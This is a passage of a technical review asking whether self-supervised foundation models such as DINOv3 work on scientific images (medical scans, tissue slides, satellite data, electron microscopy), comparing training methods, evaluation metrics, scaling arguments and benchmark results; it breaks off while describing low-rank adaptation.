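# Scale and self-supervision in scientific imaging: does the foundation-model recipe transfer?

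## What is being claimed, and where does the claim come from?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on a broad body of data, which many other people then adapt to their own tasks. A group of more than a hundred people, convened at Stanford, introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it. They also admitted that they did not fully understand how sound a foundation these models provide. Most of the famous examples at the time were language models, but the group thought the natural sciences were as likely to be affected as law or healthcare.

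Most foundation models learn by self-supervision. In supervised learning, a person labels every training example with the right answer, such as whether a tissue sample is cancerous or healthy. In self-supervised learning, a program computes the training goal from the data itself, for example by hiding a word in a sentence for the network to predict. Labeling takes money and expert time, while raw data is often plentiful, so self-supervision allows far larger training sets.

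Scientific imaging looks like an obvious place to use this recipe. A hospital may hold thousands of scanned tissue slides, each with billions of pixels, but have detailed labels for only a few. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging*, see strong promise in foundation models because medical labels are scarce, uneven and expensive. But people who say that the recipe "works" for scientific images may mean several different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another, so we need terms to distinguish them.

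### Training without labels

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to images that are alike in ways that matter. Most large encoders today are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into small square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and let every patch exchange information with every other. They produce one embedding for each patch and one for the whole image. The common sizes are ViT-S, with about 21 million parameters (adjustable numbers), ViT-B, with 86 million, and ViT-L, with 300 million. Older convolutional networks have a stronger inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others, because their design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. Transformers have fewer assumptions built in, so they need more data.

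Four ways of training such an encoder without labels are relevant to this report, and they differ in what the network has to predict and from what input.

Contrastive learning asks the network to recognise two altered copies of the same image. SimCLR, a well-known version, makes two "views" of every image in a batch by random changes, or augmentations: it crops the image, shifts its colours and blurs it. The encoder embeds all the views. Given the embedding $z_1$ of one view, the network must pick out its partner $z_2$ from among all the other views in the batch. The quantity it minimises is

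$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_1,z_2)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_1,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, the sum runs over the candidates, and the "temperature" $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. The loss falls when partners move together and everything else moves apart. As Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, point out, the augmentations decide what the encoder learns to ignore. If the two views differ in colour, the encoder learns that colour does not matter.

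Self-distillation drops the comparison with other images. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, each receive a different view of one image, and the student must reproduce the teacher's output. There is an obvious way to cheat: both copies could give the same answer for every image. Researchers call this collapse, and the methods in this family consist largely of devices against it. In DINO, the best-known of them, the training signal adjusts only the student. The teacher's parameters follow as a slow running average,

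$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \xi\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\xi)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

with $\xi$ rising from 0.996 towards 1 during training. DINO also subtracts a running mean from the outputs, so that no single answer can take over. The views include both large and small crops, so the student often has to infer from a small corner of the image what the teacher saw in most of it.

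A masked autoencoder (MAE) needs no second view of an image, so nobody has to decide in advance which changes to the image are harmless. The program hides some of the image's patches, the encoder processes only the visible ones, and a small second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels. After training, the user discards the decoder and keeps the encoder.

The fourth method also hides part of the image, but the network predicts the embedding of the hidden part instead of its pixels. I-JEPA is the standard example. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains that this lets the network skip pixel-level detail and concentrate on content. The families have since partly merged. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 add a patch-level version of embedding prediction to DINO's image-level matching, and the teacher supplies the targets for the hidden patches.

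### Testing an encoder

An encoder is useful only once it is applied to a task, and there are two main ways to do that. In a frozen probe, the tester keeps the encoder fixed, computes embeddings for a labelled dataset and fits a simple classifier to them. Common choices are a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, and a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new image the most common label among the training images with the closest embeddings. Because these classifiers are weak, a high score has to come from the encoder. In fine-tuning, the tester continues training the encoder on the new task, which takes far more computation and usually needs more labels.

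The choice of test can change how encoders rank, so a claim that one beats another means little without the evaluation protocol. Balestriero and colleagues note that the inventors of the masked autoencoder argued for fine-tuning because probe results did not predict fine-tuning results, and that contrastive methods tend to do worse than masked ones under fine-tuning. The most successful frozen encoders combine masking with self-distillation.

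Accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. It misleads when one class is rare. If one slide in a hundred contains a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" is 99% accurate. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Mean average precision (mAP) suits search and object detection. Average precision summarises, for one class or query, how few false positives accompany the true positives as the system lowers its threshold. mAP is the mean of these values over all classes or queries.

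Segmentation, the task of outlining structures pixel by pixel, is usually scored by overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover, and mIoU is its average over classes. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. For a single outline, Dice equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.50 is a Dice of 0.67. Dice is always at least as high as IoU for the same prediction, so a Dice score from one study cannot be compared directly with an IoU from another.

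### From masked words to DINOv3

The recipe first worked in language. Google's BERT learned by filling in masked words and the GPT models learned by continuing text, and both could then be used for many tasks they had not been trained on. Progress on images took longer because a network can predict a masked word by choosing from a limited list, but an image patch can take too many values to list. Early researchers instead trained networks to colour in grey photographs, undo rotations or reassemble shuffled images, but the results fell short of supervised training.

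Around 2020, contrastive and self-distillation methods came close to the performance of supervised networks on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. In 2023, Meta released DINOv2, a network of 1.1 billion parameters trained on 142 million images selected automatically from the web. On a range of tasks, it was the first self-supervised model to match or surpass open versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions.

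*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the same approach up to 6.7 billion parameters and about 1.7 billion images. With the encoder frozen and a linear classifier on top, DINOv3 reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.3% for DINOv2 and 89.3% for the best model trained with captions. On ADE20k, a segmentation benchmark of everyday scenes, it scored 55.9 mIoU, against 49.5 for DINOv2 and at most 42.7 for the caption-trained models. An object detector of 100 million parameters, trained on top of the frozen encoder, scored 66.1 mAP on the COCO benchmark, level with the best fully fine-tuned rival, which trained about two billion parameters. Few users run the full model. The team also trained a family of smaller networks to imitate it, and other researchers often test these instead. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, uses four of them, with 86 to 307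 million parameters.

DINOv3's performance depended on the choice of training images as well as on scale. Meta started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and kept a tenth of them, chosen to cover visual concepts evenly. The team then added images that resembled those in selected existing datasets, and used only ImageNet pictures in a tenth of all training steps. In a shorter trial run, a model trained on the raw pool reached 70.1% on a benchmark of plant and animal species, while the same model trained on the final mixture reached 87.0%. Nobody labelled the images for training, but people did decide which kinds of image to include, partly with the eventual tests in mind.

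The other detail concerns long training. As the 7-billion-parameter model trained, its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, while its segmentation score began to fall after roughly 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. The embeddings of individual patches were losing their link to their own location. The remedy, which the team named Gram anchoring, compares the student with an earlier and healthier version of the model through the loss

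$$\left\| X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\|_F^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ is the student's embedding of one patch, and $X_G$ holds the same for the earlier model, so each product lists how similar every patch is to every other. The penalty keeps the student's similarities close to the earlier model's but otherwise lets the embeddings change. It raised the ADE20k score from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered the ImageNet score by about 0.2 points. Scientific tasks such as outlining cells depend on patch embeddings, so a group that trained a bigger model for longer and tracked only a classification score could miss this kind of damage.

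The final training run took 61,440 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about nine million. Running a settled recipe once therefore takes far less compute than developing it, which is probably the best practical reason for a scientific field to copy it.

### Four claims in one

Siméoni and colleagues write that their recipe "is generic and can be applied to any image domain". Versions of that sentence now appear across the sciences. It contains at least four claims, and any of them can fail while another holds:

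- (a) Encoders trained on web images work on scientific images as they are.
- (b) The same recipe, rerun on a field's own images, gives better encoders.
- (c) More data and larger models keep helping.
- (d) No design specific to the field is needed.

Many groups act on claim (a) without stating it. *A Mixture of Experts Foundation Model for Scanning Electron Microscopy Image Analysis* (2026) includes an ImageNet-trained masked autoencoder among its baselines because transferring natural-image representations to scientific imaging is "common practice". The claim is supported if a frozen web-image encoder performs nearly as well as the field's own best encoder on tasks that matter to the field. A wide gap would weaken it, as would good performance only on coarse categories with obvious differences in colour or texture.

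Claim (b) has led to many in-domain encoders, meaning encoders pretrained on images from the field that will use them. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023) introduced UNI, which was pretrained on over 100 million tissue patches from 100,426 slides. *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer* (2026) lists others, including Virchow for pathology and Prithvi for satellite images, and gives the gap between natural and scientific images as the reason for building them. A fair test would change only the pretraining images, but few comparisons do this because a field's own encoder usually also differs from the web-image encoder in size and training method.

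Pretraining on images from the target domain is not always better, either. Balestriero and colleagues pretrained several methods on either ImageNet or the target dataset, for the same number of steps, and compared their accuracy on the target. With DINO, pretraining on the target dataset raised accuracy on scenes (57.2% against 54.4%) but lowered it on plant and animal species (41.9% against 46.3%). With SimCLR, accuracy on species fell by more than ten points. These datasets all contain ordinary photographs, so the results cannot settle whether the same holds for microscope images, but they show that claim (b) can fail even on the kind of images the recipe was developed for.

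DINOv3 includes an early test of the recipe on satellite images, comparing a model trained on 493 million of them with a web-trained model of the same size. The satellite model estimated tree height better, with a mean error of 2.02 metres against 2.17 on a French dataset. The web model was better at outlining objects in aerial photographs, scoring 71.4 mIoU against 64.8 on one benchmark. Claims (a) and (b) can therefore each look right, depending on the task, though the web model was trained on over three times as many images.

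Claim (c) concerns scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how performance improves with model size, data and computation. Niu and colleagues call this predictable improvement a hallmark of foundation models. For scientific images, the claim would gain support if error kept falling as a team added images or parameters and changed nothing else. A plateau would count against it, and so would a finding that a smaller but more varied collection does as well as a huge one. Results on web images already give reason for caution. Web-DINO, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on uncurated data, scored 42.7 mIoU on ADE20k, well below the 49.5 of DINOv2, which has 1.1 billion parameters.

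Claim (d) concerns whether a training recipe's details can be copied into a new field with few changes. The satellite DINOv3 is a clear example of such copying, since the team kept the web model's settings and changed only the colour normalisation and the length of training. Stanford University researchers working on medical scans observed that most groups also reuse the augmentations that worked on natural photographs. The worry is that these choices depend on properties specific to photographs. *Domain-specific foundation models for science applications*, a study of radar images and low-dose X-ray body scans, adapts the methods because most of them have been tuned to natural images. Claim (d) would be weakened if a redesigned recipe beat the copied one with the same data and computation, in several fields and by more than ordinary tuning would yield. If the two performed equally well, the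 redesign would be unnecessary.

Claims (b) and (d) are easy to confuse. A pathology encoder that outperforms DINOv3 supports (b), but it supports (d) only if its developers kept the recipe unchanged. Someone could also accept (b) and reject (d) if they think that copying the recipe already gives better results than pretraining on web images, and that redesigning it would do better still.

All of these comparisons are between large pretrained models, but a scientist can also train a small network from scratch on the labels at hand. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested this option in three areas, including satellite imaging, in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*. Simple supervised networks, which were lightly modified standard designs, matched or outperformed the latest foundation models. Where that holds, a scientist may have no reason to use an in-domain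 encoder, even if it outperforms every web-image encoder.

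## Why might scientific images need methods of their own?

Anyone who doubts claim (d), that no field-specific design is needed, has to point to something in scientific images that the copied recipe handles badly. The usual candidates are the ways these images differ from the photographs used to develop the recipe.

### How scientific images differ from photographs

A scientific instrument records a quantity, whereas camera software adjusts colour and brightness until a picture looks right to a person. In infrared microscopy of tissue, a pixel value measures how strongly the tissue absorbs light at one wavelength, which depends on the proteins, fats and nucleic acids present. Brightening the image by a tenth therefore gives absorption values that the instrument did not measure. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these values with the colours of H&E, the standard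 pink and purple tissue stain, which it describes as largely qualitative.

The number of channels varies too. A photograph has three, while a scientific image may have one or, with some instruments, thousands. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two European satellites. Sentinel-1 records two channels of radar, and Sentinel-2 records thirteen channels, from visible light to shortwave infrared. The pretrained models in common software libraries take three channels, so a user of Sentinel-2 has to discard ten or alter the network.

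Size also means something different in scientific images. A dog can fill a photograph or occupy one corner of it, depending on where the photographer stood. In a satellite image, every pixel covers a known area, 0.3 metres across for the WorldView-3 satellite and 500 metres across for MODIS. A transformer's patch of 16 by 16 pixels therefore spans about five metres of ground in a WorldView-3 image and eight kilometres in a MODIS image.

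Most photographs have a main subject and a right way up. Researchers have trained encoders by making them predict how far a photograph has been rotated, which works only because photographs have a top. Tissue tiles and satellite images have no top, and often no main object. A tumour may fill only a small part of a tile, and users of satellite images typically want a label for every pixel. At ten metres per pixel, the world's land covers nearly 1.5 trillion pixels.

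The signal can also be faint compared with differences unrelated to the science. The earliest signs of diabetic eye disease are tiny red dots, but the retinal photographs used in one contest to detect the disease varied by clinic, camera and date. In microscopy, *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of testing models to how laboratories produce the images.

Finally, scientific samples come in clusters. Oh and colleagues worked with 9,639 tissue tiles from only 14 patients, so for anything that varies mainly between people, the effective sample size is closer to 14. Satellite labels cluster too, because ground surveys cover some places and not others. Splitting such samples at random puts related ones in both the training set and the test set, which inflates the test score.

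### The case for specialised methods

Rolf and colleagues conclude that satellite data is a distinct modality for machine learning, as text and photographs are. They object to what they call "lift and shift", the practice of applying methods built for photographs to satellite data with minimal tailoring.

Advocates of tailored methods cite several cases in which tailoring helped. A small network with rotation built into its design mapped land cover better than a larger ordinary network. Another land-cover network achieved state-of-the-art results at nearly a hundredth of the usual size, because its designers assumed that the type of land at a point depends only on its immediate surroundings. Masked autoencoders did better with patches hidden in a structured pattern than with patches hidden at random.

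Other items on the list support a weaker conclusion. Supervised pretraining on satellite images improved performance by up to 18% over ImageNet pretraining, but this supports using in-domain data (claim b), not a new design. Position papers also tend to collect favourable results. Rolf and colleagues do acknowledge that ImageNet models have worked well on some satellite tasks after fine-tuning, though on others they did much worse than a randomly initialised network.

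They also point out that convolutional networks arose from the needs of photographs, transformers from language, and U-Net, a popular segmentation network, from biomedical images. But these designs have since spread to other uses, and transformers are now the standard large encoders for photographs. So a specialised problem can inspire a good method, and that method may turn out to be general.

Most of their proposals concern priorities and institutions. They want benchmarks that reflect real use, including tests in regions far from the training data, and that take into account the cost of running a model over whole countries. They ask conferences and funders to treat satellite work as machine learning research in its own right, and to value studies of deployed systems even when the studies introduce no new algorithm. They want efficient models for users with little computing power, and more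 caution about openly sharing data that shows where and how people live.

Oh and colleagues offer survival bias as a reason to expect the standard methods to transfer badly. Researchers try many methods, and those that score well on photographs attract further work while the others disappear. After enough rounds, the surviving methods suit pictures that people take for other people to look at, but the field calls them generic. Some of their components, such as convolution and attention, also drew on ideas about human vision. Failures on scientific images can go unnoticed because the copied method still beats a weak baseline and because researchers seldom publish disappointing results.

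Their own demonstration is a single case, in which networks did worse on infrared images than on stained images of the same tissue. They say this failure is "not universal" and that their labels may have favoured the stained images, because the annotators worked from those.

The incentives in this story are plausible. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) list reasons for choosing a foundation model in medical imaging that are unrelated to accuracy, such as faster research and a well-known name that can be explained with a citation. They based the list on reasoning rather than a survey of researchers, and they note that the wish for novelty pushes people towards building their own models.

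If survival bias from selection on photographs has shaped the methods, a design's rank on ImageNet should predict its rank on other photographs but be a poor guide to its rank on scientific images. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) tested this in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* by training 500 convolutional architectures from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. Ranks on ImageNet agreed strongly with ranks on museum photographs of insects, and moderately with ranks on coral reefs and skin lesions. On a set of ordinary scenes, however, the architectures that did best on ImageNet tended to do worse. The number of classes explained part of this. When the team cut ImageNet to two classes, the architectures' ranks became practically unrelated to their ranks on the full ImageNet, although the photographs came from the same source.

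In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 pretrained networks on six practical tasks. Among networks above 70% accuracy on ImageNet, ten further points of ImageNet accuracy came with gains of half a point or less on eye disease, melanoma, leaf disease and satellite land use. The gains were about one point on wildlife photographs from camera traps and nearly three on microscope images of proteins in cells. They were largest on the images least like web photographs, which is hard to reconcile with survival bias.

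*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025), a later test on ecology, found similar results. It compared 46 pretrained encoders on nine tasks, and ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in their scores. The rank correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among encoders above 75% on ImageNet. Some of that drop is expected, since correlations weaken when the models compared are nearly equal. Among the leading models of each family, SigLIP 2 had both the highest ImageNet score and the best ecology average. ImageNet is therefore a poor guide for choosing between two good encoders, but these studies give little support to the stronger idea that it has biased methods towards human vision.

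### The case for general methods

The best-known argument against specialized methods is Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, and the program improves. Later its progress stalls, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features displaced hand-designed ones. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Sutton lists symmetries among the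 things researchers should stop building in, which is a direct argument against building rotation into a network.

He also grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". He would therefore expect the victories that Rolf and colleagues list, so those victories can't settle the dispute. The dispute depends on whether the advantage of a tailored method shrinks as data and computation grow.

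Applying the lesson to scientific images raises two difficulties. First, the copied recipe still depends on human knowledge, because someone has to choose the augmentations, and that choice determines what the network learns to ignore. Second, Sutton's argument is about computation, while some fields run short of images first. *UCell* (2026) argues that biomedical training data is scarce, that checking it takes specialised knowledge, and that the success of scaling has probably drawn attention away from improving small models. Satellite imaging has no such shortage. The European Copernicus archive held 66 petabytes in January 2024, over a thousand times the 45 terabytes of raw text from which OpenAI filtered the main training data for GPT-3. The bitter lesson is therefore more likely to hold for satellite images than for images of a rare disease with a few dozen patients.

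*Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) suggests that some tasks on photographs have a critical dataset size, beyond which networks work on almost all real-world images without explicit prior assumptions. In a scientific field that keeps inventing instruments, the critical size may keep changing.

A second argument for general methods is that the choice of training images should matter less as models grow. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that large networks are converging on the same way of representing the world, whatever their design or data, because all the data comes from one reality. They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Networks also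 favour simple solutions, and this preference strengthens as they get bigger. If this held for scientific images, an encoder trained on web images and one trained on in-domain images would end up much alike.

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues give the same $n$ inputs to two networks. For each input $i$ they find its $k$ nearest neighbours under each network, $S_A(i)$ and $S_B(i)$, and average the overlap:

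$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means the two networks agree on every neighbour. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Agreement between the two kinds rose as the language models improved, but the score reached only 0.16, and they leave open whether that is a strong result.

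They also state limits that matter for scientific images. Two networks cannot converge if their inputs contain different information, and a colour photograph contains no shortwave infrared. Their argument covers only systems that must do many tasks, so a specialised system may do better with a shortcut. Even if scale is sufficient, it is not necessarily efficient.

The evidence for convergence is disputed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the embeddings are unrelated. Longer embeddings raise the chance level of measures that compare all the distances at once, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. The paper corrected for this by shuffling the inputs so that they no longer corresponded and taking the resulting scores as the zero point.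 Most of the convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. The networks' embeddings still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can erase a real trend, so the question of overall geometry remains open.

The agreement about neighbours that survives the correction is useful because a nearest-neighbour probe relies on it. But models that agree about everyday scenes may not agree about cells or galaxies, so *The Platonic Universe* (2025) tests the hypothesis in astronomy.

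### Which differences would survive more data?

Few of the differences call for a new architecture. The judgements in this table are rough, and the evidence is thin for everything except orientation.

| Difference | What it calls for | Could more data remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated values | Preprocessing and augmentations that preserve them | Not if training rewards the network for ignoring them |
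| Many channels | At least a new input layer | Only data that includes those channels |
| Fixed physical scale | Tiles at a known scale, or pixel size as an extra input | Probably, if the images cover the full range of scales |
| No upright orientation | Rotated copies during training | Largely |
| No main object | Training goals and outputs at the level of patches | Unclear |
| Variation between instruments | Images from many instruments, and normalisation | Only data from more instruments |
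| Correlated samples | Splitting and counting by patient, place or plate | Only more patients, places or plates |

Orientation is the best test because researchers have two clear ways to handle it. They can build an equivariant network, whose output changes predictably when the input rotates, or train an ordinary network on rotated copies. Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, compared twelve pathology models and found that the embeddings of those trained with rotated copies changed significantly less under rotation, so changing the augmentations was enough for that purpose.

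Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, measured what remains of the problem. They showed each classifier all eight rotations and reflections of a tissue tile and averaged its outputs,

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{g} f(g\cdot x)$$

where $g$ runs over the eight transformations. If a classifier already ignores orientation, the averaging changes nothing, so the gain shows how much orientation still matters. On a test with 31 tissue classes, averaging added 1.98 percentage points for general-purpose encoders, 0.50 for tissue encoders, and less still for the largest models. The reason is surprising. The embeddings of the tissue encoders moved about as much under rotation as those of the general-purpose encoders. But tissue encoders placed the classes further apart, so the movement seldom carried a tile across a boundary.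 Better pretraining had made the symmetry matter less without teaching it any better.

Work outside scientific imaging gives mixed evidence on whether scientific images need their own methods. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined 410 image classifiers and found that better training or greater scale reduced their inconsistency under transformations more than an architectural fix did. The inconsistency grew on images unlike the training data, which is a concern for anyone who plans to use a new microscope. In protein structure prediction, AlphaFold 3 dropped the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this as part of a trend among large generative models in science, whose developers found that augmentation gave similar performance more simply and efficiently.

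The strongest counterexample is *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), which compares an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how simulated rigid objects move and collide. When the ordinary transformer trained on rotated copies for enough passes over the data, it needed no more data than the equivariant one. But the equivariant network stayed ahead by a similar factor at every computing budget across a thousandfold range, whereas Sutton's pattern would suggest that a built-in symmetry loses its advantage as computation grows. The result is weaker evidence for images because the symmetry of simulated physics is exact, and because the team counted theoretical operations, although networks with equal counts could differ tenfold in actual training time.

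For the other differences, the kind of data usually matters more than the amount. Rolf and colleagues cite models for spotting damaged buildings that lost up to 30% of their accuracy at a new disaster site, and more images of the old sites would not obviously have helped. In the eye-disease contest, Fang and colleagues found that newer architectures brought no significant improvement, while stronger colour and geometric augmentation raised the score by 0.03, in a contest where the winner scored 0.936. Calibrated values are the hardest case for advocates of scale, because a network trained to match a brightened copy with its original learns to discard absolute brightness, and training it on a billion more images would only reinforce this.

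### What each side predicts

If the advocates of general methods are right, the advantage of tailored methods should shrink as models and datasets grow, and each generation of encoders trained on web images should come closer to matching those trained on images from the scientific field itself. The foundation-model recipe should need little more than a new input layer and sensible augmentations to work on scientific images. Where a tailored method still performs better, it should be because images are scarce.

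If the specialists are right, tailored methods should keep their lead when both kinds of method have the same large budget, as the equivariant network did in simulation. The lead should be widest for tasks that depend on absolute values or on channels that photographs lack, and small for tasks that a person could do by looking at a colour picture. Methods copied from work on photographs should also lose more accuracy on a new instrument or at a new hospital, even when they match the tailored ones on familiar data.

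## How far do models trained only on web images get?

Claim (a), that encoders trained on web images work as they are on scientific images, is the easiest of the four to test because it requires no pretraining. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested it, mostly with frozen encoders, on medical scans, electron microscopy and telescope images. The web-image encoders beat models built for the field on some tasks but were close to useless on others.

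### The DINOv3 medical benchmark

In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the widest of these tests. They evaluated three of the smaller DINOv3 networks (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L), always frozen, on X-rays, CT, MRI, PET, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and electron microscopy.

DINOv3 accepts flat images with three colour channels, while many medical images are grey, three-dimensional or both. An X-ray has one grey channel, so the team copied it three times. A CT scan is a stack of grey slices, and the encoder processed each slice separately. To classify a scan, the team averaged the slice embeddings into one. To outline an organ, they kept the embedding of every patch, stacked the slices' patch grids in order, and trained a small 3D network to label every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel). The encoder therefore cannot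 connect a spot on one slice with its continuation on the next, although the small 3D network can. In classification, averaging may dilute a finding that appears on just a few slices.

On chest X-rays, ViT-L, an encoder trained on photographs, roughly tied with BiomedCLIP, which learned from about 15 million captioned images in research articles. On NIH-14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions, ViT-L reached an AUC of 0.7865 and BiomedCLIP reached 0.7771. On RSNA, a set of 29,700 X-rays for detecting pneumonia, ViT-L scored 0.8708 and BiomedCLIP scored 0.8831. This is an impressive result for ViT-L, although BiomedCLIP covers all of biomedicine and does not specialize in X-rays.

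The CT result looks stronger. On 18 abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart or calcified arteries, ViT-B with a linear classifier scored 0.798, compared with 0.731 for CT-CLIP, a model pretrained on CT scans and their reports. But CT-CLIP learned from only about 50,000 scans, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The lead also depends on the classifier. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, ViT-B scored 0.737, and the other two model sizes scored below CT-CLIP.

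The table lists these results alongside a selection of the others. Each DINOv3 figure is the best of the three model sizes, which slightly favors DINOv3.

| Task | Measure | Frozen DINOv3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 conditions, chest X-ray | AUC | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
| 18 abnormalities, CT | AUC | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Tumour in a lymph-node slide | AUC | 0.840 | 0.965 (UNI) |
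| Surgical tool or background | IoU | 0.922 | 0.902 (SAM 2, a general segmentation model that receives a box around each tool) |
| Which surgical tool | IoU | 0.640 | 0.762 (TraSeTR, a specialised network) |
| Ten organ and tumour tasks, CT and MRI | Dice | 0.737 | 0.814 (nnU-Net, a specialised network) |
| Tracing neurons, electron microscopy | Variation of information (lower is better) | 2.77 | 0.88 (CAD, a specialised method) |
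| Tumours, whole-body PET and CT | Dice | 0.145 | 0.625 (VSmTrans, a specialised network) |

The Dice score for the ten organ and tumour tasks is the mean of ViT-B's ten individual scores, because the average printed in the paper, 0.713, does not match them.

Models trained only on web images fail most clearly on tissue slides. After each slide was cut into tiles, a small trained network took a weighted average of the tile embeddings, so that the few tiles containing tumour could count for more. ViT-S reached an AUC of 0.840, about the same as the 0.842 of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 trained on ImageNet. UNI, which was trained on tissue, reached 0.965. On slides from hospitals absent from the training data, UNI was right 94% of the time and ViT-S 76%.

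In electron microscopy the task was to trace every neuron through slices of brain tissue. The score, variation of information, compares the predicted division of the image $S$ with the true one $T$:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = H(S\mid T) + H(T\mid S)$$

Here $H(S\mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains about a pixel's predicted segment when its true neuron is known. It rises when a program splits one neuron into pieces, and the second term rises when the program merges two neurons into one. A perfect tracing scores zero. On mouse tissue, ViT-S scored 8.97, ViT-B 5.08 and ViT-L 2.77, against 0.88 for the best specialised method. ViT-S's error was therefore about ten times the best method's and ViT-L's about three times, though Liu and colleagues describe all of these errors as an order of magnitude worse than those of the specialised methods. They did not run the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so it is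 unclear how much further the gap would close.

PET scans show where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, which many tumours absorb in large amounts. Hospitals usually combine PET with CT, which shows anatomy. Given only the CT images, all three DINOv3 networks scored a Dice of 0.00 at outlining tumours. These zeros are hard to interpret because in some of the runs the network labelled everything as background. The specialised networks all received both PET and CT, so the benchmark does not show how well any method could do from CT alone. On whole-body scans, the best DINOv3 score was 0.109 with PET alone and 0.145 with both kinds of image. With PET alone, ViT-L marked 65% of the tumour tissue, but only 7% of what it marked was tumour. On a second dataset, of head and neck cancers, DINOv3 came much closer to the specialised networks, scoring 0.401 against 0.559.

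Larger networks did not reliably help. ViT-B did worse than ViT-S on tissue slides, and ViT-L did worse than ViT-B on CT classification, although in neuron tracing each increase in network size cut the error sharply. Higher input resolution did not reliably help either. On NIH-14, the AUC peaked at 512 by 512 pixels and then declined. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scaling laws of natural images do not carry over consistently to medicine. Three small networks, all trained to imitate the same large model, are weak evidence for a conclusion about scaling laws, but the results do show that medical users cannot assume the biggest available encoder is the best.

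### Electron microscopy and a corrected result

Outlining mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with energy, is easier than tracing neurons in electron microscopy images. *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?* (Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann, 2026) uses two public datasets for this task. Lucchi++ has 165 training images and 165 test images of the mouse hippocampus. VNC has only 17 training images and 3 test images of the nerve cord of a fruit fly larva.

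They compared the ViT-L versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of the caption-trained CLIP. In one set of runs they froze the encoder and trained only a small decoder on top. In the other they also adjusted the encoder slightly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap substitute for full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction,

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

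where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose product has rank at most $r$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. With $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, the decoder and the corrections together made up about 2% of the model's parameters.

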